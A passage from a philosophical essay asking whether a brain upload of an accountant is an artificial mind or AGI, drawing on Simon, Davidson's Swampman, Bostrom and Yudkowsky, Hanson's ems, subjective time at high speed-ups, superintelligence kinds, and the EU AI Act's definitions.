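In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) noted that his dictionary defined "artificial" partly as "not genuine or natural" and listed "sham" and "spurious" among its synonyms. He asked readers to take the word neutrally, as meaning man-made. His research group had preferred phrases like "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence".

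If "artificial" means man-made, the upload is artificial, but so are many other things. Simon counts corn and cattle as artifacts, and writes that a ploughed field is no more part of nature than an asphalted street. He adds that people usually make artificial things without full forethought, so the upload could qualify even though nobody planned the accountant's character. But copying is an unusual way to make something, because the copy takes its form from the original. A museum's plaster cast of a dinosaur footprint, for example, is an artifact that gets its shape from a dinosaur's foot.

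Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a narrower meaning of "artificial", "the product of deliberate design", which fits the emulator (the software that runs the model) better than it fits the mind. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1990 imagined copying a mind without designing it. Engineers might reproduce the circuitry of a person's nervous system in a computer by a method that "required no insight" into why the computer then had thoughts, or what passed for them. Rapaport compares this with today's machine-learning programs, which are also opaque to the people who build them. So if the upload isn't artificial because it lacks a designer, a large language model may not be artificial either, and hardly anyone would accept that. A defender of the design meaning can reply that developers choose what a model's training rewards, while whoever makes the upload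 takes whatever the scan contains.

Many people use "artificial" to mean simply "not biological". The upload is then artificial whatever its history, but this definition would exclude some beings that are clearly artificial in some sense. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss the replicants of the film *Blade Runner*, who are biologically almost indistinguishable from people but are manufactured as adults with fictional memories. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, thought that a project at IBM to program an intelligent robot would probably count as AI, while a project at the chemical company DuPont to brew an organic android probably would not. He warned that the contrast could mislead, because living material wasn't the crucial issue. The accountant's upload resembles the IBM robot in being a program on a computer, and the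 DuPont android in that nobody programmed its way of thinking.

"Artificial" can also mean that something is an imitation. Simon writes that artificiality connotes "resemblance from without rather than within". Glass coloured to look like sapphire is an artificial sapphire, while a man-made gem that is chemically indistinguishable from sapphire is a synthetic one. Rapaport draws the same distinction between a paper flower and a laboratory diamond. The upload resembles the accountant from within, because it reproduces the steps her brain takes from a question to an answer, so "synthetic" suits it better, although it is still an imitation in some respects if Seth is right that it feels nothing. Calling the upload synthetic doesn't show that it isn't an AGI. Rapaport argues that AI researchers are themselves trying to make synthetic intelligence, meaning real intelligence created in a laboratory,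 so if they succeed, de novo AGI won't be an imitation either.

Deliberate design is the only one of these meanings that separates the upload from an AGI built from scratch, and the distinction is clear only if the AGI's designers understand what they are building.

### From a faithful copy to a lucky accident

Suppose the company then makes several more programs, all with roughly the accountant's breadth of ability. The table compares three rules for classifying them. The broad rule counts any manufactured program of that breadth as an AGI. The origin rule makes an exception for minds that came from human beings, and the resemblance rule for minds that work as human minds do.

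| Program | Broad rule | Origin rule | Resemblance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful upload of the accountant | AGI | Human mind | Human mind |
| Her upload with edited motives | AGI | Human mind, unless the edits outweigh what came from her | Depends on the edits |
| Average of a hundred scanned brains | AGI | Human mind, but nobody's in particular | Human mind only if it thinks like a person |
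| Neuromorphic system | AGI | AGI | Depends on how closely it follows the brain |
| Program identical to her upload, written from scratch | AGI | AGI | Human mind |
| Program identical to her upload, produced by chance | Unclear, since nobody set out to make it | Not a human mind | Human mind |

Editing is the mildest change. The company might remove the upload's wish for time off and make reconciling ledgers its greatest pleasure. The upload would still have the accountant's memories, but the company would have chosen its strongest motive. A change of motive isn't enough to make a mind artificial, since an antidepressant can also change what someone wants. Simon's cattle are a closer comparison. He calls them artifacts because breeders reshaped an evolved animal to suit farmers. The edited upload would be artificial in the same way, to the extent that the company had reshaped it for its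 own purposes. Because that is a matter of degree, it is hard to give a yes or no answer based on origin.

To average the accountant's brain with ninety-nine others, engineers would have to decide which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another. Averaging would probably blur together the connections that store each person's memories. If the resulting program worked at all, it would have no childhood and no sister. A defender of the origin rule can still call it human, because everything in it came from human brains, as everything in a composite photograph comes from real faces. The defender can also point out that every child is a mixture of two people's genes. But the best reason for calling the upload human was that a human life had formed its mind, and the averaged mind was not formed by any single life.

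The neuromorphic system takes only general principles from brains, so under the origin rule it is an AGI. But scientists find such principles by studying many brains and keeping what they have in common, which is similar to averaging them. It is hard to say how much detail the engineers must discard before a human mind becomes a brain-inspired machine. The resemblance rule could even count the neuromorphic system as more human than the averaged program, because if a family raised it for eighteen years, it might think more like a person than the program does.

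Identical programs cause the most trouble for the origin rule. In principle, programmers who have never heard of the accountant could write a bookkeeping assistant with an invented past and, by coincidence, produce a file that matches her upload bit for bit. A random-number generator could also produce the same file. This could only be a thought experiment, because even a program with one bit for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would come up by chance once in $2^{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ attempts on average. Under the origin rule, one of the three files is a human mind and another is an AGI. But if the files were stored on unlabelled drives and a technician mixed them up, no test of the programs could show which was which.

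Classifying things differently because of their history alone isn't absurd. A perfect counterfeit banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and that matters because a banknote's value depends on who issued it. But someone who asks whether a program is an AGI usually wants to know what it can do, and all three files can do the same things.

The broad rule requires an AGI to be manufactured, and nobody manufactured the mind in the random file, at least not on purpose. If the upload is an AGI and the random file isn't, the broad rule depends on history too. Its defenders could avoid this by dropping the manufacturing requirement and counting any program of human breadth that runs on a man-made machine.

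### Swampman

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) quotes a 1987 passage in which Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson still thought the replica couldn't recognise his friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place", and he didn't see how it could have any thoughts.

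The random file is a software version of Swampman. It would describe a sister's wedding, but no wedding caused the description. In the upload's case, the wedding changed the accountant's brain, the scanner recorded the change, and the program preserves it. So someone could agree with Davidson about Swampman and still hold that the upload has thoughts. Davidson also didn't think that a thinker must have had an ordinary birth. Rapaport quotes him as writing that discovering his best friend had hatched from an egg would probably not change his opinion that the friend could think. Unlike Swampman, the friend would have spent years learning about the world.

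Millikan agrees that Swampman doesn't think, but she puts more weight on his lack of an evolutionary history. She argues from what she calls "real kinds", groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that people can learn about the whole group from a few samples. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of one another's genes. Davidson and Swampman briefly form a real kind, since they have the same inner structure. But Swampman doesn't belong to a real kind with other people. If humans generally salivate at food, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts that conclusion, but says it follows only by logic, because no causal process connects human traits to Swampman's.

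The upload does have such a connection, because the company copied it from a human being. Psychologists could therefore learn about it by studying people, and the copying would explain why their findings applied to it. Millikan's theory might still exclude the upload. She argues that human psychology must be anchored to the historical species, which determines "in what hardware" mental functions have to run, and the mental functions of its members have never run on a server.

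Many philosophers think Swampman obviously has thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which he was the main obstacle to accepting theories that base mental content on a history of evolution and learning. A forum post with nearly the same title, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, presents a version of such a theory that gives his thoughts meaning. In that version, it makes sense to see his thoughts as aimed at matching the world, much as it does to see a chess grandmaster's moves as aimed at winning. If that is right, even the random file could have meaningful thoughts, and the upload wouldn't need its human history to think.

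Millikan also asks whether disputes like this are only about words. She retells William James's story about campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its belly towards them. They disagreed about whether they had gone round the squirrel. Someone who goes round a thing normally passes to its north, east, south and west, as well as passing its front, sides and back, so nobody had needed to decide which of these "go round" meant.

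"Artificial" may be ambiguous in the same way. Until now, everything people have built to do mental work has run on a machine and lacked a human past. An upload would run on a machine but have a human past, and existing usage doesn't settle which feature matters. The choice is about more than words because it affects what we can predict. Grouping the upload with people lets us predict that it would need rest, and grouping it with AI systems lets us predict that the company could copy it like other software. Millikan allows one thing to belong to several real kinds, so the upload could belong with people for some purposes and with AI systems for others.

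### Language models also come from people

Large language models pose a problem for the origin rule because they also come from human material, the text that people wrote. If coming from human minds is enough to make the upload human, it is not obvious why a language model should count as an AGI, even one with human breadth of ability.

One answer is that a language model is a cultural technology rather than a mind, more like a library than a librarian. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this view "bibliotechnism" and raises a difficulty for it. Models can use new names to refer to new things, and no earlier writer can have established what those names refer to. This would be easy to explain if the models had beliefs and intentions of their own. According to one philosophical theory, they do if assuming so explains their behaviour well, whether or not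 they are conscious.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's words get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Steffen Koch thinks a model's names get their meaning through chains of communication that lead back to those people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the chains reach the model, but holds that its outputs can still be meaningful and true. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, also disputes the claim that a word's "natural history" makes a model's use of it refer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that at least some models have internal representations with a meaning of their own. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the views into five standard positions. On any view that relies on history, the upload has a stronger claim than a language model to mean what it says. When it mentions "my sister",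 the words trace back through the scan to the accountant's own dealings with her sister, and not only to sentences that other people wrote.

Language models can also imitate a particular person. LessWrong's page on whole brain emulation lists a November 2024 post about "sideloading", which means modeling someone by giving a language model a very large prompt. The company could sideload the accountant from her emails instead of scanning her brain, but the result would be an imitation rather than an emulation.

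Behaviour is often a poor guide to what causes it. Simon gives the example of a weight bouncing on a spring and a charge oscillating in an electrical circuit, which obey equations of the same form:

$$m\ddot{x} + c\dot{x} + kx = 0 \qquad\qquad L\ddot{q} + R\dot{q} + \frac{1}{C}\,q = 0$$

$x$ is the position of the weight and $q$ is the charge. The weight's mass $m$ corresponds to the circuit's inductance $L$, the friction $c$ to its resistance $R$, and the spring's stiffness $k$ to the inverse of its capacitance $C$. If the values match, the weight's motion and the charge have the same graph, and nobody could tell from it which device produced it. Similarly, the accountant's emails might contain her totals without showing how she reached them.

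A copy of her brain would preserve much that she never wrote down, such as a grudge she hid from a colleague or the mistakes she noticed before pressing send. It would also preserve how she responds to new situations. If she had never discovered a fraud, her emails would contain no example of her reacting to one, and the sideload would have to rely on what other people in its training text had done.

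A model that learns from a person's output might still recover some of her mental machinery. To predict her emails well, it may have to represent what she wants and believes, and it could learn more from recordings of her speech or eye movements. If engineers trained a network on recordings of her neurons, it would be hard to say whether they were imitating her or copying her. An upload and a language model both come from people but differ in how much human mental machinery they keep, so knowing that a system has a human origin doesn't tell us how much it has kept.

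### Equal status and special duties

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that origin is also irrelevant to moral status. Under their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and "differ only in how they came into existence". They think most people already accept this about human beings. In vitro fertilisation involves deliberate choices, but it doesn't make a child matter less. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other.

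Origin can still matter indirectly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that if a procedure during pregnancy caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's moral status would be different. But the reason would be that the child had no mind, and a child born without a brain through natural causes would have the same status.

A human clone would owe her existence to a laboratory procedure, yet few people would say that she had artificial intelligence. So copying a human being doesn't have to produce an artificial mind. The comparison with an upload is imperfect, since cloning copies only genes, and the clone would then grow up and form her own mind.

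Schwitzgebel and Garza reach a similar conclusion in their No-Relevant-Difference Argument. They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must justify it. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant way, so they deserve similar consideration. Anyone who wants to treat the accountant's upload worse than the accountant must therefore identify a relevant difference. A lack of consciousness might qualify, but having been created from a scan would not. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties count. They imagine a society that discovers some of its members were built from raw materials as infants, and they call it "a cruel moral mistake" to demote those people because of the discovery.

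Their view does allow past relationships to matter. The upload comes from someone with a real sister and friends, while the random file has never had any connection with them. If such connections affect moral status, two identical programs could differ in status, which the ontogeny principle rules out.

A mind with equal status can still be owed special duties. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that the creators or owners of an artificial mind may have such duties to it, as parents do to their children. Schwitzgebel and Garza give the example of a robot with a fully human range of thought and feeling, which costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription and tells the robot that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old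 so that they can afford a boat. A company that deleted a conscious upload to save on server costs would be in the same position.

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) adds that creators should make fair provision for the beings they create, and are responsible for what those beings do to the extent that the creators control what they are like. If the faithful upload falsified a client's accounts, the company could say that it had chosen whom to scan but hadn't shaped her honesty. Its excuse would be much weaker if it had edited the upload to care only about a tidy balance sheet. In either case, Bostrom would hold the upload fully responsible for its own actions, provided it was a competent moral agent.

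### Origin as evidence

Even if a human origin isn't part of what makes a mind human, it can be good evidence of what the mind is like. Suppose someone spends an hour discussing tax with an unfamiliar program. If the program came from a scan of an accountant's brain, it very probably remembers a childhood, gets bored and feels guilty when it lies, although none of this came up in the conversation. Nobody could safely assume any of that about a program that developers had trained on text.

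The same goes for consciousness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that people rarely doubt that other humans are conscious, and that other humans both behave like them and have similar brains. An AI might behave like a person but be built quite differently. An upload keeps the organisation of a human brain, though not its material, so there is more reason to think it has feelings than there would be for a language model that said the same things.

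This evidence matters less as people learn more about the program itself. Let $M$ be a complete description of the program and its hardware, $O$ its origin, and $T$ a trait such as a tendency to get bored. Then

$$P(T \mid M, O) = P(T \mid M)$$

Someone who could understand the program's whole mechanism would learn nothing more from its origin. A randomly generated file identical to the upload would get bored exactly as quickly. Origin matters only for traits defined partly by history, such as really remembering a wedding rather than seeming to.

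In practice, nobody is likely to understand a program the size of a brain that well, so the scan could remain the best guide to the upload's character for a long time. But it would become less reliable with every edit and with experience. Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation's experiences will keep changing it after the scan. After a year of ordinary work, the accountant would still be a good guide to her upload, but after a few centuries of subjective time she might not be.

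## What running faster changes and what it leaves human

A few centuries of experience would take the upload a few centuries at normal speed, but on hardware that ran it a thousand times faster, the company could fit each century into about five weeks. Neither the upload's material nor its human origin settled whether it is an AGI, but its speed might, because no human has ever thought a thousand times faster than everyone else.

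### Subjective time

Subjective time is the amount of thinking or experience an upload goes through, measured by how long a biological brain would need for it. If $s$ is the speed-up factor, then

$$T_{\text{subjective}} = s \times T_{\text{outside}}$$

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine someone dropping a coffee mug in front of an upload that runs at 1,000 times normal speed. While the mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails.

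| Outside time | Subjective time at 1,000 times | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.3 days |
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 8 hours | 11 months | 900 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

In the other direction, a subjective year takes just under nine hours at 1,000 times and about 31 seconds at a million times.

This is different from time seeming to drag or fly. If the accountant is bored, an hour may feel to her like three, but her brain has still done only an hour's work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the same point about stimulant drugs, which can make thoughts race but probably don't change the speed of the brain's basic operations much. The drugs more likely make the brain jump between thoughts faster and spend less subjective time on each one.

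### How fast an upload could run

The main reason to expect large speed-ups is that neurons are slow. The fastest ones fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one, without making it smaller or rewriting its software. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports from the book that electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster.

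Those figures describe single components. All 86 billion neurons in a brain work at once, but a computer has far fewer processors. Each one has to calculate many neurons in turn, which uses up much of the speed advantage. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simulation in which each processor core handled about 700 neurons.

Their review follows a decade of attempts to speed up one standard model, which covers the circuitry under a square millimetre of cortex, or about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. When researchers proposed the model in 2014, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity. By 2023, a cluster of 35 boards with reprogrammable chips ran it at 20 times biological speed, and Senk and colleagues think 100 times is plausible. The BrainScaleS system runs 10,000 times faster than biology because it gives every neuron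 its own analogue circuit, so all the neurons run at the same time. So far, only a scaled-down version of the model fits on it. *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that a related chip could learn while running at 1,000 times biological speed, and that its speed doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Nobody has come close to this with a whole human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 linked computers in a Chinese supercomputer. The synapses in their model never change, so an upload built this way couldn't learn a new tax rule, however fast it ran. Adding computers also helped less and less. A simulation of half a brain got 93 percent of the ideal speed-up on 9,216 computers but only 71 percent on 18,432, because the computers spent more time waiting for one another's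 signals. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are memory and the connections between machines, not processing power.

The speed of light sets a harder limit. At a million times normal speed, a signal that crosses the brain at 150 metres per second would have to cross a brain-sized machine at 150 million metres per second, which is half the speed of light. The machine could therefore be only about twice as wide as a brain. At 1,000 times normal speed it could be 2,000 times as wide, or roughly 300 metres, enough for a large data centre. The equipment adds further delays. The cortex simulations update every neuron at least every tenth of a millisecond of model time. At 100 times real speed, that allows one microsecond per update, and a message between two computers takes about half a microsecond even on a modern network.

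Faster uploads also cost more to run. Hanson expects the cost to be roughly proportional to speed over a very wide range. His reasoning, as Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, is that an upload running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but no more memory, because it still has only one brain's contents to store.

Energy is a serious obstacle with present hardware. According to Senk and colleagues, BrainScaleS uses about 12 nanojoules each time a signal crosses a synapse, while a brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule). The chip uses at least 15,000 times as much. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so on these figures the accountant's upload would need at least 300 kilowatts at normal speed and 300 megawatts at 1,000 times that speed. Hanson assumes that future hardware will use much less energy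 than a brain does at the same speed. In his talk about the book, his best guess is that the typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

### The same steps in less time

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation gives a reason to think that running a mind faster doesn't change it. Their rule for the brain's next state, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, measures time in steps and doesn't specify how many seconds a step takes.

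Suppose the company runs one copy of the upload at normal speed for ten years and another at 1,000 times normal speed for just under four days. Each copy works in a virtual office where the clock, the colleagues and the view from the window all run at that copy's speed. Since the two copies get the same inputs at the same steps, they go through the same states in the same order, apart from any random noise in the model. They have the same arguments with their colleagues and finish with the same memories. Without contact with the outside world, neither could tell whether it was the fast one. Hanson says fast and slow ems are "exactly the same minds".

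In his argument about superintelligence, Chalmers similarly assumes that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence. He also asks whether each way of making AI is "extendible", meaning that people could easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably is, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible, since greater accuracy doesn't add intelligence, and faster hardware only produces the accountant's answers sooner.

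In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours and presumably still lack human insight. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

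The comparison is a little unfair to the accountant. A dog can't read, take notes or decide to learn algebra, so extra time does very little for it. A person can use extra time to learn things that make later thinking more effective. But there must be some problems that the accountant would never solve, however much extra time she had.

Chalmers's assumption is also easier to apply to a mind's inner workings than to its results. He measures intelligence by a system's outputs, and people outside judge those outputs by their own clocks. An upload that answers a client's difficult question in half an hour may have spent three subjective weeks on it. The client can't easily tell whether the upload is cleverer than the accountant or just had longer to think. Intelligence tests usually have time limits for people too, and Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in their list of ten abilities. So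 whether the fast upload is more intelligent depends partly on how we use the word, but our usage doesn't change how closely its reasoning resembles the accountant's.

### Living among slower people

Everything in the virtual office ran at the upload's speed, but in an ordinary job the clients would run at normal speed. When people talk, they often leave about 0.2 seconds between turns. At 1,000 times normal speed, the upload would wait more than three minutes for each reply to begin. A half-hour call with the accountant's sister would last three weeks for the upload. If it asked its manager a question on Friday evening and got an answer on Monday morning, it would have waited almost seven years and might have forgotten why it asked.

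Hanson describes a fast em's surroundings as "a world of granite and rock", in which almost nothing moves. At 1,000 times normal speed, an em would experience a one-second spreadsheet recalculation as a 17-minute wait, and Hanson expects ems to do more work in their heads because of delays like this. A robot body would have to be only a millimetre or two tall to feel natural at that speed, because small limbs can move faster. To an em in such a body, gravity would seem weaker and the wind stronger. Hanson expects most ems to work in virtual reality instead.

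*machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post about Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, gives a reason to think that running faster could affect an upload's character. It argues that human intelligence is dominated by how slowly people communicate compared with how fast they think. If emotional intelligence comes from that limit, it might be impossible to reproduce without the limit. An upload that runs 1,000 times faster than the ordinary people it works with faces a limit 1,000 times tighter. But two uploads running at the same speed can communicate as quickly, relative to their thinking, as two people can, so the argument is a reason to worry about fast uploads that can talk only to slower minds.

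Hanson expects ems to gather in groups with similar speeds so that they can talk normally. They would also have to be physically close. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, which becomes a tenth of a millisecond at 1,000 times human speed. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so ems running at that speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other for a signal to go there and back without a noticeable delay. He thinks the groups would form a class system, with faster ems at the top.

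### Isolation and long life

Vinge guesses that a mind superhuman only in its speed "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He doesn't define burning out or give any evidence. He had just been discussing a mind a million times faster than its keepers, which would live through more than 57,000 subjective years in three weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, three weeks is 57 years, which many people live through without losing their sanity, so his guess is much less alarming for the accountant's upload than it sounds.

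The closest human evidence comes from prisoners in solitary confinement and from small crews who spend the winter at polar stations. Long solitary confinement harms many prisoners' mental health. Since the upload has the accountant's emotional make-up, it would probably suffer too if the company left it alone for several subjective years. But prisoners also lose control over their daily lives and have very little to see or do, whereas an upload could have a pleasant virtual house and a library. The upload's situation could also be worse, because it could spend 200 years alone, which no prisoner has done. The human evidence is a good reason not to leave an upload alone, even over a weekend, but it can't show what centuries of isolation would do.

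A long life might change the upload even if it had plenty of company. Hanson compares brains to old software, which becomes harder to adapt as programmers keep modifying it. Older people know more than young people but learn new things less easily. He therefore expects ems to retire, after perhaps a century of subjective time according to his talk, or within a few centuries according to his book. At 1,000 times human speed, a century takes 36 days, so the upload could struggle to learn new things little more than a month after the company starts it.

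Hanson also expects ems to prefer peace to excitement as they age, form stronger attachments, lie less and become more agreeable and conscientious. People already change in these ways, so older ems would still be recognisably human, and an employer might even welcome the changes. However, Hanson is extending trends seen over several decades to lives several times longer than any human life. Nobody knows whether a brain can keep storing memories for 300 years, or whether the upload would still remember the sister's wedding after that long.

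The emulation formula helps separate these effects from speed. Isolation changes the inputs $I$. A long life adds more steps. If the upload or its owner edits the program, the rule $f$ may change. Speed alone causes none of these changes, and all of them could happen at normal speed given enough time. But running faster makes them happen sooner by the outside clock, so the people in charge have less time to notice. If an engineer inspected the upload once a week, it would live for 19 years between inspections.

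The company could prevent most of the isolation by running other uploads at the same speed, although they would be expensive. It could also slow the upload down for phone calls, as Hanson expects ems to do when they deal with ordinary people. Neither measure would keep the upload close to the accountant's sister, who would seem to live one day for every 2.7 years the upload lived. To stop the upload from ageing too much, the company could run it at 1,000 times human speed for only nine hours a year and pause it the rest of the time. It would then age about as fast as the accountant does. Or the company could go back to an earlier saved copy, but the upload would lose everything it had learned since then. Editing is the easiest change to rule out in principle, because the company could refuse to let anyone, including the upload, alter the program.

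### Ten years of study in four days

Suppose the company uses the speed for training. On Monday morning it gives the upload textbooks, recorded lectures, practice exercises and tutors that run at the upload's speed, then runs it at 1,000 times human speed until early on Friday. By then the upload has studied for ten subjective years. It knows roughly what the accountant would have known at 50 if she had left work at 40 to go back to university.

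The upload should now know chemistry and calculus, the two subjects that kept the accountant from full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. If it has the aptitude to learn them properly, it could pass. It could also learn Portuguese, which would bring it a little closer to Morris and colleagues' Competent level. But if each profession takes three years to learn, ten years is enough for only three. A month at 1,000 times human speed would give it 82 years, enough for 27 professions, although it would forget much of the earlier training, and the inflexibility Hanson describes might set in before the end.

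Running an uploaded mind faster wouldn't speed up some kinds of training. A student nurse has to see how real patients recover, and a chemist has to wait for reactions to finish. Simulated patients and laboratories would help only if they were accurate enough, and making them accurate would require observing real patients and reactions at their normal speed.

A faster upload gains new knowledge by studying. A copy that did the same ten years of study at normal speed would pass and fail the same tests at the end. Under definitions that depend on what a system knows or can learn, speed therefore affects only when the upload qualifies.

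Speed matters more for definitions that depend on how much work a system gets done. OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to "outperform" people at most economically valuable work, which could mean working better or working faster. If closing a company's books takes the accountant 120 hours, her upload could do it in about seven minutes at 1,000 times her speed, if its software kept up. If outperforming means working faster, the upload would outperform every human accountant on its first day without having learned anything. After 26 hours of training, it might do the same at another desk job. It would gain much less in work that involves waiting for customers or patients, or for paint to dry, so it might still not outperform people at most work. If outperforming means working better, the upload has improved only by having more time to check its figures, and it still knows nothing about most other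 jobs.

Speed wouldn't be enough to meet the definitions that require beating the best people in every field. An average chess player who took a week over each move would play better than usual but would probably still lose to a grandmaster who took a minute. Similarly, running faster probably wouldn't make the accountant's upload as good at original mathematics as the best mathematicians.

### Whether a fast upload is superintelligent

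Vinge calls a mind that is superhuman only in its speed an example of "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, though he finds it hard to say exactly what it would be like. Bostrom calls the first kind speed superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that has the abilities of a typical human mind but is much faster. The accountant's mind is fairly typical, so her upload fits this definition when it runs at 1,000 times human speed.

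A sped-up upload could be a speed superintelligence and yet fail several definitions of AGI, because those definitions require more than a typical human mind can do. In Chalmers's terms, it would be AI but not AI+, since AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Calling the upload superintelligent is accurate only if the listener understands that "super" refers to speed.

*Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's two other kinds of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. The thousand copies of the accountant considered earlier were a modest attempt at the collective kind. They need about as much computing power as one copy running 1,000 times as fast, but by Grace's account they need far more memory, since each copy's brain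 has to be stored separately. The single fast copy can also finish a ten-year education in four days, which no member of the group can do, even with the others' help, because each year of study builds on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a group's main advantage over one fast mind is its variety of knowledge and approaches, and a group of identical copies has very little of that.

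The guide also reports Bostrom's view that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. Chalmers more modestly suggests that emulated brains on faster hardware might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. An upload of a gifted computer scientist might do this. The accountant's upload could study computer science for a subjective century and still not have a useful new idea, so speed alone would probably never enable it to create AI+.

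If fast minds could design faster computers, their speed might increase very quickly. Chalmers describes this as a "speed explosion" and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers every two subjective years, and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two outside years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The total is

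$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

after which the speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but the researchers might still approach the physical limits quickly. He points out that this could happen without any increase in intelligence, leaving minds that were extremely fast and no cleverer than before. The calculation also assumes that better computers need only more thinking. New chips have to come out of factories, and factories would not speed up just because the designers had. Hanson thinks that faster ems would not add much to economic growth for their speed alone. He expects the growth to come mainly from factories being able to make workers as quickly as they make machines.

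### Which clock should count

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what should happen if an upload commits a crime and a court sentences it to four years in prison. At 1,000 times normal speed, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years for the upload, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half.

They propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which, when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say they are only formulating the principle, not arguing for it, but the example of the two copies in their virtual offices suggests an argument. If both had the same toothache from the first day to the last, they would go through the same pain, step for step, and complain about it in the same words. It is hard to see why the pain should matter a thousand times less in one of them because its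 computer was faster.

On this principle, if the accountant and her fast upload both had toothache, the upload should get help first, because every hour of delay would mean an hour of pain for her and six weeks of it for the upload. An eight-hour shift without a break would be eleven months of continuous work for the upload. This assumes that the upload is conscious. If Seth is right that it isn't, there is no subjective duration to count.

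The principle also applies only where the length of the experience is what matters. As a punishment, making an upload experience 4,000 years in prison for falsifying a client's accounts would be monstrous. But courts also imprison people to protect the public, and that protection depends on how much time passes outside. If the upload experienced a four-year sentence in a day or two of outside time, its clients would get very little protection, even if it regretted its crime throughout. The court could avoid the conflict by running the upload at normal speed for the whole sentence.

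## What the classification changes in law, forecasting and safety

A court could sentence an upload only if the law allowed it to hold a program responsible. *H. B. No. 469*, now before the Ohio General Assembly, would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable" and make the owner or user responsible for the harm instead. If the accountant's upload were an AI system under the bill, the company would be liable for the falsified accounts, and no judge could send the upload to prison.

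### Legal definitions of AI

Most legal definitions of AI are based on what a system does, with little about where it came from, so the upload fits much of their wording. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. The upload runs on a machine, plans its own work, and can decide from a pile of invoices what to enter in the ledger. Whether it "infers" in the Act's sense is less certain, because the preamble lists machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge as techniques that enable inference, and copying a brain is neither. But these are listed as examples, so a regulator could probably treat the upload as an AI system.

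The Act also has rules for a "general-purpose AI model", which must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition is easier to meet than most definitions of AGI because it doesn't require the model to match experts or even average people in each field. The accountant can keep books, plan a holiday, write a letter of complaint and teach a trainee, so her upload would have a good chance of qualifying.

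The Act's strictest rules for such models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if a model's training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The company never trained the upload, but the upload might still cross the threshold if regulators counted everyday learning as training. At $10^{18}$ operations per second, Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate for running an upload, it would reach $10^{25}$ in 116 days. If regulators didn't count everyday learning, the presumption would never apply, however capable the scanned person had been.

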